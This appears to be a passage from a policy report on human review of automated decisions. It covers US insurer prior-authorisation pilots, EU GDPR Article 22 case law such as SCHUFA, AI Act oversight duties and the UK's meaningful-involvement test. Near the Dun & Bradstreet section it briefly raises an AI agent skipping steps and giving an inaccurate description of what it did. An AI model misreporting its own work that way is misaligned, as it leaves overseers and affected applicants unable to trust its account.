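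The pilot's one threshold based on measured performance applies to doctors. A provider who wins approval for at least 90% of ten or more requests can skip the review, according to National Law Review's *Willy Wonka and WISeR* (2026). The exemption began in Washington state in July, with the other states to follow. Ten requests are very few for such a decision, because a provider whose requests deserve approval 80% of the time would still have at least nine of ten approved about 38% of the time.

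WISeR was still running in early December 2026. In July, the Senate rejected a motion to take up a repeal, 46–50. A House committee had approved a ban on funding the pilot, but that bill stalled. The current spending law expires on December 11, which gives Congress another chance to stop it.

### When the clinician becomes a crumple zone

Elish named the "moral crumple zone", the expert who takes the blame without real control, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The moral crumple zone instead protects the technical system and its makers. One of her examples is the Air France flight that crashed in 2009. The autopilot disconnected and left the pilots in a confusing situation they had little practice handling, but public accounts concentrated on their mistakes.

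The insurance cases fit this idea only in part. Like Elish's operators, the Cigna doctors were called the decision-makers but had very little involvement in the decisions. But patients sued the companies, not the doctors who signed, so the blame has not stayed with the doctors. The signatures did let the insurer present a batch of automated mismatches as physicians' judgements. Rules that name a clinician as the decision-maker could still shift more of the blame to her in a later case.

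Under WISeR, the company's clinician reviews the refusal, and a regular Medicare contractor then denies any claim because of it. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over some claims to the companies. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act to Notice* (2026) also concluded that CMS should have submitted the plan to Congress first. A patient who appeals is challenging a denial by a contractor that never judged the case. The company should be accountable for the refusal, and CMS for a payment scheme that rewards it.

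The clinician needs enough time on each case for the reserved step to be more than a signature. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours. At five minutes each, they would take 25,000 hours, or the full-time work of about 75 doctors over the two months. SB 1120 sets no minimum review time, so an insurer under pressure to cut costs can still give its doctors too many cases.

The reviewing clinician needs the medical records and the treating doctor's reasons, not just an on-screen notice that the request fails the criteria. The decision letter must also give the clinician's reasons, because the treating doctor can't supply a missing test result without being told it is missing.

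Finally, the reviewer must be free to disagree with the software. STAT reported in 2023 that naviHealth set staff a target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of nH Predict's estimates. UnitedHealth denies using the tool to refuse care. A reviewer with that target would have a reason to follow an estimate she thought was wrong, even if the final decision was formally hers.

Regulators could check these conditions by recording how long clinicians spend on proposed refusals and how often they reject those refusals. A low rejection rate could mean good software or careless review, as in the experiments on people who check agents' work. Outside experts can find out which by re-examining a random sample of refusals. The inspector general did this in 2022 with 250 refused requests at 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers and found that 13% of the refusals were wrong, according to the US physical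 therapists' association (APTA, 2022). Unlike appeal figures, that rate includes refusals nobody challenged. Some of the errors came from manual review and others from computer systems, so a regulator should sample the clinicians' decisions as well as the software's.

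## European law: when an automated preliminary step counts as the decision

A clinician's signature on a refusal satisfies some of the US insurance laws, even if software has in effect already chosen to refuse. The signature matters less under European data protection law, where producing an automated result can itself count as the decision if the person at the last step nearly always follows it.

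Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, present their own case and contest the decision.

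The word "solely" had long been a concern, according to Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*. On a narrow reading, an organisation could avoid the rule by having an employee approve each result.

### The SCHUFA case

SCHUFA is a German company that predicts whether people will repay their debts. It compares each person with others who have similar characteristics and passes the resulting score to businesses such as banks. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and told it to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

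The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint. She then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the EU's highest court. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union applied three conditions:

1. There must be a decision. The court held that this term is broad enough to include the calculation of a credit score.
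2. The decision must be based solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's score was.
3. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

The court concluded that when a score plays a "determining role" in granting credit, producing the score is itself an automated decision. It looked for human involvement in producing the score, so a bank loan officer's later approval made no difference.

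The court also wanted to close a gap that would arise if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring. The bank would have to, but usually could not, because it doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates the score. The ruling places the duties under Article 22 on the scoring agency as well as the lender, as Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*.

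The ruling did not make credit scoring illegal. The Wiesbaden court still had to decide whether German law provides a valid exception, according to Michalsons.

### Which of the bank's steps would count

Article 22 protects people, not companies, so it would not apply to most of the bank's business customers, but it could apply to a sole trader. Suppose the agent does the first four steps on a sole trader's file and an analyst makes the final decision.

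| Automated step | Would it count as a decision? |
|---|---|
| Intake | Usually not, because the applicant can supply a missing document. It could if the software closes incomplete applications and nobody looks at them. |
| Document extraction | Probably not by itself, because it copies facts and leads to no particular outcome. |
| Sanctions screening | Yes, if a possible match almost always leads to refusal. No, if an analyst first compares dates of birth and other details. |
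| Risk rating | Probably, if a "high" rating almost always leads to refusal. This is the closest parallel to SCHUFA's score. |

If the agent also made the final decision, that step would plainly count.

The parallel is inexact because SCHUFA and the lender were separate companies. The bank does all five steps itself and can explain each of them, so there is no gap in legal protection. A court might instead treat the whole check as one decision and examine whether the analyst really took part in it. If the analyst approves whatever the agent proposes, the result would probably be the same.

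To change that, she would have to judge the applicant herself. Like the insurers' clinicians, she would need the original documents, enough time and the freedom to disagree, and she would have to disagree when the file gave her reason to. In the reading of the judgment given by Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, even if people took part in the banks' decisions, they followed the scores almost every time.

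The bank can test whether the analyst defers to the agent by running an experiment on old, closed files. A high rate of agreement is not enough to show this. In the experiment, some analysts see a file with its original "medium" rating, and others see the same file with the rating changed to "high". If the change raises refusals from 10% to 85%, the rating largely determines the result, but if it raises them only to 15%, the analysts are mostly relying on the documents. No court has adopted this test, but it measures the influence that mattered in SCHUFA's case.

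Even if the rating counts as a decision, the bank may be able to use it under one of the exceptions. One exception covers automated decisions authorised by law, and the GDPR's preamble gives fraud and tax-evasion monitoring as examples of permitted purposes. The bank would have to identify such a law and check that it includes safeguards, or rely on another exception.

### Explaining the procedure actually used

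A person can contest an automated decision only if they know how the organisation reached it. The GDPR therefore gives them a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice interpreted that phrase in February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because she failed Dun & Bradstreet's automated credit check. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good, which made the refusal hard to understand. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law by not explaining the logic behind the check. The court responsible for enforcing that finding then asked the Court of Justice what Dun & Bradstreet had to do in practice.

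The customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, according to the judgment as quoted by datenschutz notizen. The company did not have to hand over its algorithm, and a complex formula would not have been enough, because most people could not learn from it why they had been refused. The court suggested that an organisation might explain how much different personal data would have changed the result. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, a court or data protection authority can examine the material in private and decide what the person may see.

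The word "actually" matters most for AI agents. A scoring formula treats every applicant the same way, but an agent may skip a step on one file and do it on the next. If the bank's agent rates a sole trader without looking up her tax record, a letter describing the bank's written procedure would be false. The bank therefore has to base its explanation on the software's log for that file, not on the agent's own description of what it did.

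### Oversight duties in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets conditions for the people who oversee AI. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software that assesses people's creditworthiness. The Act's list of these systems does not include sanctions or money-laundering checks, so it probably would not cover the bank's five-step check. If the bank also used the agent to decide whether a sole trader could have an overdraft, the list would cover that use.

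Article 14 is mainly about design. The provider, which develops the system or markets it under its own name, must make it possible for the people who oversee it to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

Article 26 applies to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also tell people when it uses a listed high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. A bank that builds its own agent may be both provider and deployer.

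Neither article sets a minimum share of errors that the overseer must catch. A bank's analysts could have all the powers in Article 14 and still miss many errors, as Magentic-UI's reviewers did, so the bank would need to test them with planted errors.

Article 26 also requires deployers to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Six months may be too short, because a bank might not discover a sanctioned customer until the next scheduled review. The bank should keep the logs at least until then, as far as data protection law allows.

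Under the Act, a system on the high-risk list can be exempt from the main duties if it only does a preparatory task, such as sorting documents. But the exemption does not apply if the system profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate things like their finances or reliability. So, like SCHUFA, a provider could not avoid its duties by describing a credit score as mere preparation.

### What applies in December 2026

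Articles 14 and 26 do not yet apply to high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), by the European Parliament and Council of the EU, postponed them, along with the other high-risk duties, because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. It entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties would have begun six days later for uses such as credit assessment.

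| Rule | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | May 2018 | In force |
| AI Act high-risk duties for listed uses, such as credit assessment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act high-risk duties for regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The amendment also weakened a duty that already applied to every provider and deployer. They previously had to ensure that staff had sufficient knowledge of AI, but now have to take measures to help them develop it.

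In November 2025, the European Commission separately proposed amending Article 22 itself. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that, under the Commission's wording, Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), national governments restored that structure in a compromise text.

The Council of the EU's later draft, the *Digital Omnibus* (2026), would still make one exception easier to use by allowing an automated decision to count as "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. The bank could then rely on that exception more confidently for automated risk ratings, although a sole trader could still ask for human intervention.

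The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the European Parliament had to settle its own position before talks could begin, and it had not done so by the next day. A draft report from two parliamentary committees largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier committee draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The existing Article 22 applies until the two institutions agree on a text.

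### The UK's test of meaningful human involvement

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling.

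The consequences are milder in the UK than in the EU. UK organisations may generally make significant automated decisions if they inform the person and allow them to comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records. If the analyst's involvement were found not to be meaningful, the bank would therefore usually owe the applicant these safeguards in the UK. In the EU, it would also need one of the three exceptions.

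Under the UK regulator's 2023 guidance on AI, which predates the Act, a reviewer must actively check the system's recommendation, weigh it against other information, and have the authority and competence to reject it. Routinely applying recommendations is not enough. The Act also lets ministers specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

The UK test might produce a different result in a case like SCHUFA's. It concerns human involvement in taking the decision, so a court could find that a lender that simply applied a score had made an automated decision, without finding that the scoring agency had made one too. UK courts may take the SCHUFA judgment into account, but they don't have to follow it.

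### Recording who influenced the result

Under the EU test, responsibility depends on influence over the result, so a bank can't show who decided by pointing to the name on the final approval. The GDPR requires organisations to be able to demonstrate that they comply, so the bank must be able to show what the analyst did.

The handover record shows what information reached the analyst. A decision record should add what she could do with it:

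| Question | Example for one sole trader |
|---|---|
| What did the analyst see? | The application, the tax record, the agent's "high" rating and its reasons |
| What could she change? | The rating and the decision, without a manager's approval; she could also ask the applicant for documents |
| What did she change? | She lowered the rating to "medium" because the agent had counted a closed business as active |

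The record can't show how carefully she worked on a file she left unchanged, so the bank still needs the sample of files on which she records her own rating before seeing the agent's. The record also protects her from becoming a moral crumple zone, because if it shows that she could not open the tax record, the fault lies with whoever designed her job.

A bank that buys its ratings from another company also has to establish whether that company is a controller, an organisation that decides why and how it uses personal data. SCHUFA had duties under Article 22 because it was a controller. A supplier that only runs software on the bank's instructions is usually a processor, and those duties then stay with the bank.

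### Are the tests too vague?

Neither "draws strongly" nor "meaningful" has a numerical threshold. A bank whose analysts follow 99% of the agent's ratings can expect those ratings to count as decisions, but one whose analysts follow 80% can't tell whether they will. For scoring agencies, the answer also depends on what their customers do. SCHUFA's score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how the bank used it (Verfassungsblog, 2023). If one bank refuses 98% of people with low scores and another refuses 60%, the same score might be a decision at the first bank but not the second, and the agency may not know how either bank uses it.

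A fixed threshold would be clearer than an open standard but easy to evade. If a rating counted as a decision only when staff followed it at least 95% of the time, a bank could tell its analysts to overturn six of every 100 ratings at random, which would lower the rate to 94% without anyone reading a file. An open standard lets a court consider the time, information and authority the analysts had, as well as how often they disagreed with the agent.

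That answer works well for extreme cases, such as the batch sign-offs reported at Cigna, but less well for the bank at 80%. The bank can reduce its risk by treating the rating as an automated decision from the start. It would check that an exception applies, explain the rating and offer human review to anyone who asks. That costs less than having an analyst redo every file, and the bank would not have to prove later that her approval was more than a formality.
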